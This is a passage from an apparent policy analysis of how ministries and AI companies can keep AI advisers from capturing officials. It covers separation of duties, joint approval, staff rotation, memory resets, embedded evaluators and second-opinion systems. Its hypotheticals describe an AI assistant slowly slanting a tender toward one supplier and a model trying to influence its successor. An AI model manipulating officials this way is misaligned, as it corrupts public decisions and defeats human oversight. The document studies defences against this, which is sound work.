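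After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as listed companies generally do for their accounts.

A ministry would learn little about capture from even a strict audit under the accord. The monitoring focuses on areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to technical systems. A model could pass in every area and still favour Alder. The evidence of its effect on the ministry's decisions is in the ministry's own files and results, which the developer's auditor has no reason to examine.

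### How much protection separation gives

Separation of duties makes a series of small, reasonable steps harder to complete, because each step has to get past someone who has seen different material. But it can also make the series harder to notice, because the finance office sees the weights, the audit office sees the scores, and each may find its own part acceptable. At least one person outside the process needs to read the whole file, from the first draft of the brief to the final payment.

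Separation of duties works best when the adviser has captured one official and the others form their views without it. A captured purchasing officer can write a slanted brief, but she cannot also score the bids, release the money and certify the result. If the same assistant has given all the offices the idea that seamless records matter most, loyal and careful officials will check one another's work and still approve the slanted brief.

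Separate offices keep information outside an AI adviser's control only if they collect it themselves. A finance office with its own cost figures can contradict the adviser's brief, but it may not do so if it asks the adviser to summarise those figures. A ministry has to pay for this capacity every year, even when all the offices report the same thing and the duplication looks wasteful.

Separation can also help reverse a shift, if the reviewer has the power to reopen a decision. She can recommend changing the weights for the next tender, or ending the contract early if its terms allow it. But she cannot quickly change what officials in the other offices, who will write the next brief, have come to believe about good records systems.

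## Approval by more than one person

Multi-party approval requires several people to approve the same decision, whereas separation of duties gives each person a different part of a task. An AI adviser that has captured one official must still persuade the others to approve its proposal. This is a real obstacle when the approvers reach their own conclusions, but it adds very little protection if they all read the same advice.

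### What the main forms guard against

The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear weapon safety, normally prohibits anyone from being alone where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon or its critical components. The Air Force calls this the two-person concept and uses it to guard against mistakes and unauthorised acts by a lone individual. Each member must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong step promptly, and act at once to stop it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guards who control entry may not pair up with people inside. Missile crews apply the same idea to launches. Two officers check the order's code and turn two keys in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

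Banks and public offices use the four-eyes principle, the requirement that "business has to be effectively conducted by at least two individuals" (quoted in Schikora, 2011, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*). In a bank, one employee typically enters a large payment and another has to approve it before the money leaves. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a typing error goes through only if both people miss it. EU law also requires at least two people to direct a bank's business.

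Company boards usually decide by majority, which prevents one director or a small faction from committing the company. For mergers or changes to the company's charter, many require a supermajority, often two thirds, so that a narrow majority cannot approve them. On a board of nine, an ordinary decision needs five votes and a two-thirds decision needs six. Under either rule, a decision can pass despite the objections of the directors who looked into it most carefully.

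Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This guards against one hurried operator accepting a false match. EU or national law may waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so many of the most likely users could be exempt.

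Of these four forms, Article 14(5) comes closest to multi-party approval of AI advice, because it has two people check a machine's output. Requiring them to verify it separately is valuable, but the article does not require either person to consult evidence from outside the system, so two careful people comparing the same pair of blurred photographs may well make the same mistake.

### Nuclear weapons and the president's advisers

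American rules require two people to service a nuclear weapon, but the president alone can order its use. Military advisers may advise the president but must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that past reforms were meant to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers, whereas reformers now want to prevent an unwise first strike. Requiring a second person to turn a key does not protect against an unwise order, or an order from a leader captured by an AI adviser, because the crew would check the code and find it genuine.

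The number of people who signed a plan can be a poor guide to where it came from, as the first decision to use the atomic bomb shows. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how Harry Truman learned the details on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after becoming president. He read a memorandum in which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, presented the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Some historians conclude that Truman inherited the decision instead of making it.

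In July, Groves also wrote the draft order to drop the bomb. Army Chief of Staff George Marshall and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it, Stimson without changes. Their approval would have satisfied a two-person rule, even though Groves had written both the president's briefing and the order. This does not show that Groves had captured anyone. Stimson and Marshall knew the project well, and Knight-Boyle stresses that Truman could have prevented the bombings and chose not to.

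### The arithmetic of a shared adviser

Suppose an adviser has a probability of 0.10 of capturing any one approver, and a decision needs three approvers. If the captures are independent, the probability that it captures all three is 0.10³, or 0.001. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each approver's risk comes from an adviser they share, which captures all three whenever it captures one. That happens with probability 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.03. The other 0.07 of each approver's risk remains separate. The probability of capturing all three is then approximately

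0.3 × 0.10 + 0.07³ ≈ 0.030

This is about thirty times the risk with independent approvers. The approximation ignores a small overlap between the two terms. Engineers use a similar one for backup equipment, such as three pumps that all depend on one power supply.

| Approvers who must all consent | No shared risk | 10% of risk shared | 30% of risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
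| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0181 | 0.0349 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0107 | 0.0303 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0300 |

When approvers share 30 per cent of the risk, adding a fourth lowers the total risk by about 1 per cent, and even a hundred approvers could not reduce it below 0.03. Two approvers who share no risk would have a lower total. An organisation with three approvers would therefore reduce its risk far more by cutting the shared part from 30 to 10 per cent, which removes nearly two thirds of the total, than by appointing another person.

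The shared part could easily exceed 30 per cent where one assistant prepares every approver's papers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's score before making a decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because people anchored on the number. Two approvers who saw the same score would tend to err in the same direction even if they never spoke.

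### Bribing two officials instead of one

Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle have mostly concerned bribery, where it ought to work well because a briber has to win over two people. Schikora had 192 participants play a bribery game for ten periods, always with the same partners. A briber could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could either keep the money and do nothing or spend 4 units to return the favour. Returning the favour earned the briber 16 units and cost the public 24, taken either from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The neutrally worded instructions did not mention bribery.

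Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Members of a pair first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

Officials deciding alone completed the corrupt deal 25 per cent of the time. Pairs completed it 47 per cent of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42 per cent when they had to split it. If the members of a pair had decided independently at the solo rate, they would have completed it about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25), or somewhat more if large bribes tempted nearly everyone.

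The extra corruption came mainly from officials who objected at first and then gave way. When each member of a pair received the full bribe, both favoured the deal at the outset in 24 per cent of cases, about the same rate as for lone officials. They disagreed in another 32 per cent, and the objector gave way in nearly three quarters of those cases. When the pair had to split the bribe, the objector gave way in just over half of disagreements. More than half of the statements in the pairs' messages were arguments for trading favours strategically, and about 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others.

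*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to bribe-givers, so that two people had to agree to offer a bribe. This made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This version is of interest to companies, and Siemens emphasised the principle in its internal guidelines after its bribery scandal. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper, compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found no significant effect. Schikora's officials may therefore have given way for a reason other than the messages, perhaps because they had already seen their partner's vote.

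Unlike Schikora's officials, people approving AI advice would not usually profit together from a bad decision, which is an important difference. The experiment also had only 28 pairs. But officials who began by objecting usually gave up their objection after meeting a colleague who disagreed, which contradicts the assumption that a veto protects an organisation simply because somebody holds it. An AI adviser that had persuaded one approver could supply her with arguments to use on the next.

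### When each approver counts on the other

A second approver may also make the first one less careful. People can feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who believed nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others could hear it.

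Two people approving a document are doing something quite similar to hospital nurses who check medicines in pairs. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. Where the rules required a double check, two nurses nearly always carried it out, but one usually told the other what result to expect. Errors were about as common as when one nurse checked alone.

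No published study appears to have measured what a second human reviewer adds to a decision made with AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on human oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A plausible risk is that the first approver signs because the system is usually right and the second signs because the first did, so neither judges the decision itself.

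Joint approval can also fail when important cases never reach the second person. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although it did not test the reviewers themselves. If a ministry requires a second signature only when its AI assistant marks a decision as significant, the assistant controls when the safeguard applies. A fixed rule, such as requiring a second signature on every contract above £1 million and a random tenth of the rest, removes that control.

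### Making approvers independent

An organisation can start by briefing approvers separately. Each receives a file from different staff, and later approvers do not see the first approver's summary. For some maintenance work, the Air Force similarly divides knowledge of two lock combinations between people so that no one can open both locks. But separate files help little if the same AI assistant drafted them.

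Having one approver work without AI lowers the risk of capture more than adding another approver who uses the same adviser. In the illustrative calculation, suppose two approvers share the adviser and the third does not use it, so she has only the separate risk of 0.07. The probability of capturing all three is then (0.03 + 0.07²) × 0.07, or about 0.0024, less than a tenth of the 0.030 when all three share it. Adding a fourth approver with the same adviser would barely lower the 0.030. However, the third approver needs papers that the system did not prepare, and she may reject proposals that a better-informed colleague would have accepted.

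Approvers can submit sealed votes, with reasons, before any discussion. This extends the practice of writing down a judgement before seeing the advice by also protecting approvers from one another's influence. Schikora's pairs of officials voted separately at first too, but those votes did not count if the officials disagreed. If a single refusal had been final, and people's votes had not changed, the rate of corrupt deals among pairs receiving the full bribe would have been about 24 per cent instead of 47, which is still no better than the rate for one official deciding alone.

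Making every first vote final would be too rigid for ordinary administration, since an approver may have misread the file. An organisation could let her change a refusal only if she records the new fact that changed her mind. A colleague's confidence would not count. The organisation could also use these records to check whether approvers tend to reverse refusals after the AI system sends another message.

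Approvers from bodies with different interests have less reason to accommodate each other. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs roll dice in private and report the results, and paid them if the reports matched. Pairs lied most when both partners profited equally, and less when their payoffs diverged. A spending department and the finance ministry are therefore better joint approvers than two directors in the same department who will share the credit for a project. The Air Force takes a similar precaution with independent safety reviews of weapon systems. The reviewing organisation must not be directly responsible for designing, producing or operating what it reviews, and it has to report if it cannot guarantee its independence.

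An independent approver also needs a veto. Under majority rule, an adviser can get a proposal passed by capturing only two of three approvers. If each approver has an independent 0.10 risk of capture, the probability that at least two are captured is 0.028, compared with 0.001 for all three. The approver who works without AI would be especially easy to outvote, because her two colleagues share an adviser that could persuade them both.

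None of these arrangements guarantees independence, so an organisation should measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with more resource-intensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that two people had signed, while in an experiment testers could put known errors into the files and count how many get past both approvers. Suppose each approver alone misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, about 4 per cent will get past both. If 15 per cent do, the second approver is catching only a quarter of the errors that the first misses. Testers can easily plant wrong figures and false matches. A slanted but truthful briefing is harder, because they would first have to agree on what a fair one looks like.

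### Delay and deadlock

Vetoes also block sound proposals. If each of three approvers wrongly refuses 10 per cent of sound proposals, and they err independently, requiring unanimity would stop 27 per cent of them, while a majority rule would stop about 3 per cent. Most organisations could not tolerate blocking 27 per cent of sound proposals in daily business, so a veto makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

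Requiring unanimity makes it easier for an AI adviser to block a decision. The adviser has to capture only one of the three approvers, and in the example the probability of that is 0.27, compared with 0.10 if a single person decided. If a ministry's three approvers must all agree before it can replace its AI supplier, one official who relies heavily on the system could keep it in place for years. The ministry would do better to let any one approver suspend the system and to require all three to restore it.

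The default outcome also explains why Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate gains real authority when several superiors must agree before they intervene. The subordinate's choice stands unless every superior objects, and each additional superior makes that harder. Similarly, if an AI system's recommendation takes effect unless all the approvers reject it, adding approvers gives the system more influence. The organisation should therefore require active consent, and treat an expired deadline as a refusal wherever waiting does little harm.

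Waiting for a second approval sometimes does serious harm. The Air Force allows exceptions to its two-person concept when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. It does not accept war exercises as emergencies, and staff must report each exception. A civilian department could similarly let one official act alone in an emergency, provided that she takes only reversible steps and the other approvers review them within a day or two. Someone other than the adviser should confirm that there is an emergency, because the adviser could otherwise avoid the second approver by making matters seem urgent.

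Approvers who keep disagreeing could send the dispute, with both sets of reasons, to a person or committee that has not worked on it. They may be tempted to ask the AI system for a compromise instead, but that would let it settle the hardest cases. Referring the dispute takes longer, but when people with different information disagree, the question often deserves the extra time.

### How joint approval fares against slow influence

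Joint approval is weak against a series of small changes, because approvers normally judge each proposal against the current position. In the tenders for patient records, for example, price usually counts for 60 per cent. If an assistant proposes lowering that weight by one percentage point in each tender, price will count for half after ten tenders, and every approver will have seen only minor adjustments. A rule that requires a second signature on changes of more than two points would never apply. Approvers need to compare each proposal with a fixed starting point, such as the weights three years earlier.

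The protection from requiring several approvers also declines as reliance on the adviser grows, even if the approvers share nothing but the habit of taking advice. In Oberman's model, which uses invented values, a person follows the adviser in 18 per cent of decisions after four weeks and 80 per cent after a year. If three approvers do so independently, all three follow it in 0.6 per cent of decisions after four weeks and 51 per cent after a year. The approver who works without AI is most likely to resist this trend, provided she keeps her veto and her colleagues do not treat her refusals as a nuisance to manage.

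A second signature alone adds no information from outside the AI adviser's control. If an organisation cannot afford independent papers for every decision, a few joint approvals based on such papers are worth more than many countersignatures.

Joint approval also does little to help undo a decision, and requiring unanimity can make reversal harder, because every approver must consent to it. Expiring approvals would help. If a new policy lapsed after two years unless every approver agreed to continue it, a single doubtful official could end it. But if the same officials vote on the renewal after two more years with the same adviser, they will probably renew it.

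## Rotating overseers and resetting the adviser

An organisation can have new officials decide whether to renew a policy, instead of those who have spent two more years with the same adviser. Institutions have rotated staff for decades to guard against bribery and lax auditing. An organisation can also reset an AI adviser's memory of its users or replace the system.

### Why institutions move people on

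An inspector who has dealt with the same firm for ten years may owe its managers favours and hope for more. Even if she is honest, she may have come to share their view of which risks are normal. Objecting also gets harder with time, because a fault she reports this year may be one she overlooked last year. A new inspector owes the managers no favours and has no earlier reports to defend.

After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the partner who leads a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews it, to step down from that role after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

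Bank examiners are especially exposed to capture because some work inside the banks they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, moves the examiners in charge of large banks about every five years. Five years may be much too long. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

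Compulsory leave is a short form of rotation. US bank regulators recommend that staff in sensitive posts spend at least two consecutive weeks away each year. Some frauds need daily attention, so they tend to surface when a colleague takes over. Under Federal Reserve guidance from 1996, the absent employee should also lose remote access to the bank's systems, and colleagues should not carry out instructions she sends. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only four days off in the previous year. He told investigators that a trader who takes no holiday does not want to leave his book to someone else.

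### Bribery between strangers

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in posts exposed to corruption, without clear evidence that this would work. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999), published in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. A participant playing a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then made either an honest decision, which paid the firm and the official 36 talers each, or a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

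Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new participants, whose partners changed at random over 30 rounds. Firms with fixed partners offered bribes averaging 2.93 talers per round, and firms with changing partners offered 1.65, or 44 per cent less. Manipulated decisions fell from 43.3 per cent to 14.3 per cent. Officials with changing partners turned down bribes about as often as those with fixed partners, but they favoured the firm less often after accepting one, and the firm had no way to reward the same official later.

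Later experiments broadly agree. In Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020), officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers than to regular partners. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Periodic rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Renner (2004) reviewed such experiments and concluded that rotation and the threat of punishment reduce corruption, while moral concerns have no visible effect.

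These experiments are better evidence about bribery than about advice. Bribery depends on repaid favours, and rotation works by making repayment less likely. An AI adviser can influence someone who expects nothing from it later. The Bayreuth investors, for example, followed a chatbot's advice the first time they used it. Abbink also tested an ideal form of rotation, in which the players were anonymous and officials left nothing to their successors. In a real office, the new official inherits her predecessor's files, and an AI adviser may have a detailed record of how the office works.

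### What auditors lose and gain

Auditing is more like advising than bribery is, because an auditor needs knowledge of the client that takes years to build. Italy long required listed companies to change their audit firm every nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that incoming firms there worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in the first year but charged 16 per cent less, and later recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent reporting in the United States was also more common in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure.

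The evidence on replacing only the partner is more favourable. In China, Clive Lennox and colleagues (2014) found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. But in the United States, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. They think audit firms work hard to prevent disruption at the handover. A well-prepared successor may also adopt her predecessor's assumptions, though they did not test this.

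The improvement in a departing partner's last year suggests that rotation can work before anyone leaves. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini described a similar effect in 2010 at an Argentine bank that rotated its loan officers every three years. As the handover approached, officers reported more bad news about their borrowers, presumably because their successors would discover it anyway. An official who relies heavily on an AI adviser might also check its recommendations more carefully if she knew that someone would soon reopen them. But this works only if her successor can discover any problems, which the successor can't do from the adviser's own summary of the file.

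### The person, the memory and the model

An organisation that takes advice from AI can change who receives the advice, what the system has stored about that person, or the underlying model. Each change removes a different source of influence.

| What changes | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Her habit of accepting the advice and her stake in earlier decisions | The adviser, its stored records and the office's files |
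| The adviser's memory of her | Its record of her preferences and of which arguments persuaded her | Her trust in it, her habits and any bias in the model |
| The model | Hidden instructions and errors peculiar to that model | Trust in AI advice, documents the old model wrote and errors both models share |

A memory reset makes it harder for an adviser to tailor its arguments to one official, but it does little about what the official has already absorbed. In the trials described earlier, people felt increasingly understood even by chatbots that remembered nothing. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), a study of more than 50,000 human predictions made with and without an algorithm's advice, raises the concern that people who see such advice repeatedly may adopt the algorithm's biases as their own judgement. Deleting the system's records would not remove those biases from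 the official's thinking.

Resets also have drawbacks. Oberman points out that memory and continuity help users, who have to explain their work again when they lose them. If the organisation deletes every copy of the old conversations, it destroys the evidence an investigator would need to trace the adviser's influence. It can avoid this by removing the record from the adviser and keeping a sealed copy for auditors.

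An organisation could also give the record of past decisions to the official. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that AI memory help people reconstruct past decisions, with dates, reasons and alternative interpretations, rather than just tell them what they usually choose. The paper predicts that this would reduce learned dependence, but does not test the prediction. The predicted effect is smaller under extreme time pressure, and time pressure is common in a minister's office.

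Changing the model addresses a problem that the other two measures do not. If a supplier has secretly instructed a model to favour one firm, every new official will receive the same biased advice until someone replaces the model. A new version from the same supplier may have the same bias, so the organisation would have to change suppliers. Even then, the new model will read the old one's reports as background and may adopt their framing. A sufficiently capable model with its own aims might also try to influence its replacement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that will investigate whether models try to subvert their successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control them.

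Changing all three at once would remove the most influence, but it would leave nobody who could compare the new adviser with the old one. An official who has worked with a system for a year is more likely to notice that its replacement leaves out certain kinds of evidence. An organisation could therefore change the person in January and the model in July, accepting that each change will leave some of the old influence in place.

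### What a successor inherits

Suppose a new official takes over purchasing in the health ministry whose AI assistant favoured the supplier Alder. She opens the file on the last tender. The brief specifies "one seamless record for every patient" and weights price and integration equally, and according to the review, the project went well. She has no reason to suspect that price used to count for 60 per cent, or that the assistant wrote the brief, the case for equal weights and the review. If she uses the file as a template, the assistant's earlier advice will influence her before she asks it anything.

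A newcomer may also need the adviser more than her predecessor did. She knows less about the subject, and asking the system will often be the quickest way to learn why the office does something in a particular way. Her ignorance also makes bad advice harder to recognise. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to an adviser's quality only when someone told them the correct answers. True claims persuaded people more than false ones only in interactive conversations, and only when participants were already confident of the truth. An official new to a policy area often lacks that confidence, and she may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

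The growth curve from Oberman's model shows how much inheritance matters. With the same invented values as before (η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01), a term of 12 rounds that begins at reliance s ends at

p = 0.437 + 0.476 · s

The 0.437 is what 12 rounds build up from nothing, and 0.476 is the share of the starting level that survives them. If every successor starts at zero, reliance peaks at about 0.44 just before each handover. If each successor inherits half of her predecessor's final reliance, the successive peaks are 0.44, 0.54 and 0.57, and they then stay at about 0.57. In general, if successors inherit a share h, the peak settles at

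p = 0.437 / (1 − 0.476 · h)

| Share inherited | Reliance at the start of a term | Reliance at the end | Average over the 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| A quarter | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Three quarters | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Inheriting half raises peak reliance by less than a third but nearly doubles average reliance, because a successor no longer starts her term with a stretch of largely independent decisions. Without rotation, reliance would average 0.58 over the first 52 rounds and then stay near its ceiling of 0.83.

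A newcomer's greater need for advice could offset part of the gain from rotation. If η were 0.08 for newcomers instead of 0.05, each newcomer's reliance would reach 0.60 after 12 rounds even if she inherited none. Nobody has measured how much reliance successors inherit, or how much faster it grows in newcomers, so an organisation can't use the table to choose a rotation schedule.

Judging by the model, auditors' rotation schedules would be too slow for an adviser people consult every week. If a round lasts a week, 12 rounds take about three months. An overseer who served five years, like an American audit partner, would reach 0.80 after the first year and stay close to the ceiling for the other four. But few officials can learn a complicated job in three months, and the Italian evidence suggests that even professional auditors may need about three years with a new client. For most posts,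 improving the handover is more practical than rotating every few months.

### Better handovers

The outgoing official can brief her successor in person, without slides or notes from the AI adviser. She should say which recommendations she accepted without checking, which she rejected, and which colleagues disagreed with her. She can also name people outside the office whom she trusts. This gives the successor information that did not come through the adviser, some of which the outgoing official may never have written down.

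A captured official who briefs her successor may sincerely repeat the adviser's views, and the successor may believe them more readily because they come from an experienced colleague. The successor could therefore examine a few original files and write down her own conclusions before the briefing, just as officials can commit to a judgement before seeing advice. She also needs the rules and templates from before the adviser arrived, and a label on every document the system drafted. In the health ministry, she would see at once from these that price used to have more weight.

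A list of the adviser's past recommendations and their results would give her the feedback that participants in the trust experiments needed. Someone other than the adviser has to compile it, and it will contain few results for policies that take a long time to show effects. If these measures reduced the inherited share from half to a quarter, average reliance in the illustration would fall from 0.44 to 0.32. No one appears to have tested handovers of this kind, so it is unknown whether the measures would reduce the share that much.

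An organisation could also adapt the banks' leave rule and switch off the adviser for two weeks each year. With δ at 0.01, this would lower a reliance of 0.80 only to 0.78, so its main purpose, as in banks, would be to detect problems. Staff might discover that nobody can explain a forecast without the adviser, or that useful memoranda never reached the minister. Under conditions adapted from the Federal Reserve's, staff should have no access to the system from their own phones during the break, and should not follow checklists it has left for them.

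### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies now face a version of the bank examiners' problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent (pledge quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The evaluators are supposed to check the companies and their models, but they depend on company staff for access and explanations, so they too could gradually stop judging for themselves.

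Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

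OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are shorter and narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months. Transluce, another nonprofit, will stay for six weeks from early December, and they intend to do a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce sets out terms on access, payment, staff selection and disputes, but none on rotation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a maximum term for individual evaluators, a schedule for replacing them or a waiting period before they may return. OpenAI told US broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

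In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected how readily it objected to redactions. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in that position would have to withdraw from an audit. Replacing individual evaluators would weaken personal ties, but METR would still need the companies' goodwill to get access. Such a change would resemble rotating the audit partner, as American law requires, rather than the audit firm, as European law requires.

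Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Rotating Accenture's staff would not remove this commercial interest, because the new staff would have the same employer. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

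Rotation would also strain such small teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell contrasts METR's six people with the large, rotating teams that examine big banks. He expects the six to use most of their capacity keeping up with the material. Replacing them all at once would make it even harder to keep up. METR could instead replace two each year, so that everyone served three years and four experienced people always remained. METR should also fix the schedule in advance, because a company that could choose the dates or the replacements could use rotation to remove a difficult evaluator. OpenAI already has some control over who evaluates it, because it has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

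New evaluators could develop the same dependence as their predecessors if they used the same AI tools. When two METR staff members and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A replacement team that used the same agents could miss the same evidence. Each new team should therefore read a random sample of the original records itself.

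### What a newcomer can notice

Rotation is better than joint approval at catching influence that builds up in small steps, because a newcomer sees the whole change at once. An official who has approved ten one-point reductions in the weight given to price in tenders may not question the eleventh, but her successor may ask why price counts for so little. The successor will ask only if she knows the old weight or has seen how other ministries run their tenders.

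A new overseer who transfers from another ministry with the same AI assistant may arrive already relying on it, however good the handover. As more officials use the same few systems throughout their careers, it will become harder to find a successor whom the adviser has not influenced. An organisation could recruit some overseers from places that use a different system or little AI, though they would be somewhat less experienced.

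Frequent rotation can also destroy information that the adviser does not control. An experienced official remembers why a policy failed ten years ago and whom to call about it. If she leaves without passing this on, her successors may have only the AI system's account to rely on. A long-serving archivist or analyst who does not use the adviser could preserve some of that knowledge, so an organisation should exempt a few such posts from rotation.

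A new overseer can reverse a shift only if she has the power to reopen her predecessor's decisions. Reopening them is easier for her than for the officials who made them, because she does not have to admit a mistake of her own. She can bring back the old scoring weights for the next tender within weeks, but restoring a statistics office that her predecessor closed would take longer.

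## Second opinions from independent or opposing AI systems

A second AI system can check the first one's advice before anyone acts on it. This matters because replacing a captured official may come too late to prevent a harmful decision, such as closing a statistics office. The check's usefulness depends on what information the second system receives, how often it makes the same mistakes as the first, and what the official does when the two disagree.

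### Three ways to arrange a second opinion

Suppose the health ministry's assistant has recommended Alder for the patient-records contract. To get a blind parallel opinion, an official who has not read the recommendation writes her own version of the question and sends it to a second system, with the original bids and the hospitals' own records. Neither system sees the other's answer. A clerk compares the two answers. If they differ, the official responsible for the contract returns to the bids to find out which assumption caused the difference, because asking one of the systems to explain it would let that system settle the disagreement.

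A critic starts from the first recommendation. The ministry gives it the assistant's report and instructs it to find the strongest reasons against choosing Alder, much as the Boston Consulting Group study advised. The official reads the report and the criticism, perhaps allows the assistant one reply, and decides. The assistant frames the question, because the critic responds to what the report contains. The critic can find an arithmetic error or a weak inference in the report, but to discover that the assistant left out hospitals that overspent on integration, it needs documents that the assistant did not select.

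In a debate, two systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. Someone first turns the question into two positions, such as "buy Alder" and "buy Birch". Each system writes an opening argument, reads its opponent's, and replies for a fixed number of rounds. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. She gets a full case for each side, but neither system argues for repairing the old records system unless the person who wrote the positions made that one of the two.

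### What two biased experts reveal

The economists Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, worked out when a decision-maker learns more from two biased experts than from one. Both experts know the true state of affairs, a number θ between 0 and 1, and she does not. She wants her action y to match θ, while expert i wants it to match θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is his bias. In the simplest version, the payoffs are

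decision-maker: −(y − θ)²

expert i: −(y − θ − bᵢ)²

Everyone knows the biases, and the second expert hears the first before he speaks. The decision-maker may ignore them both.

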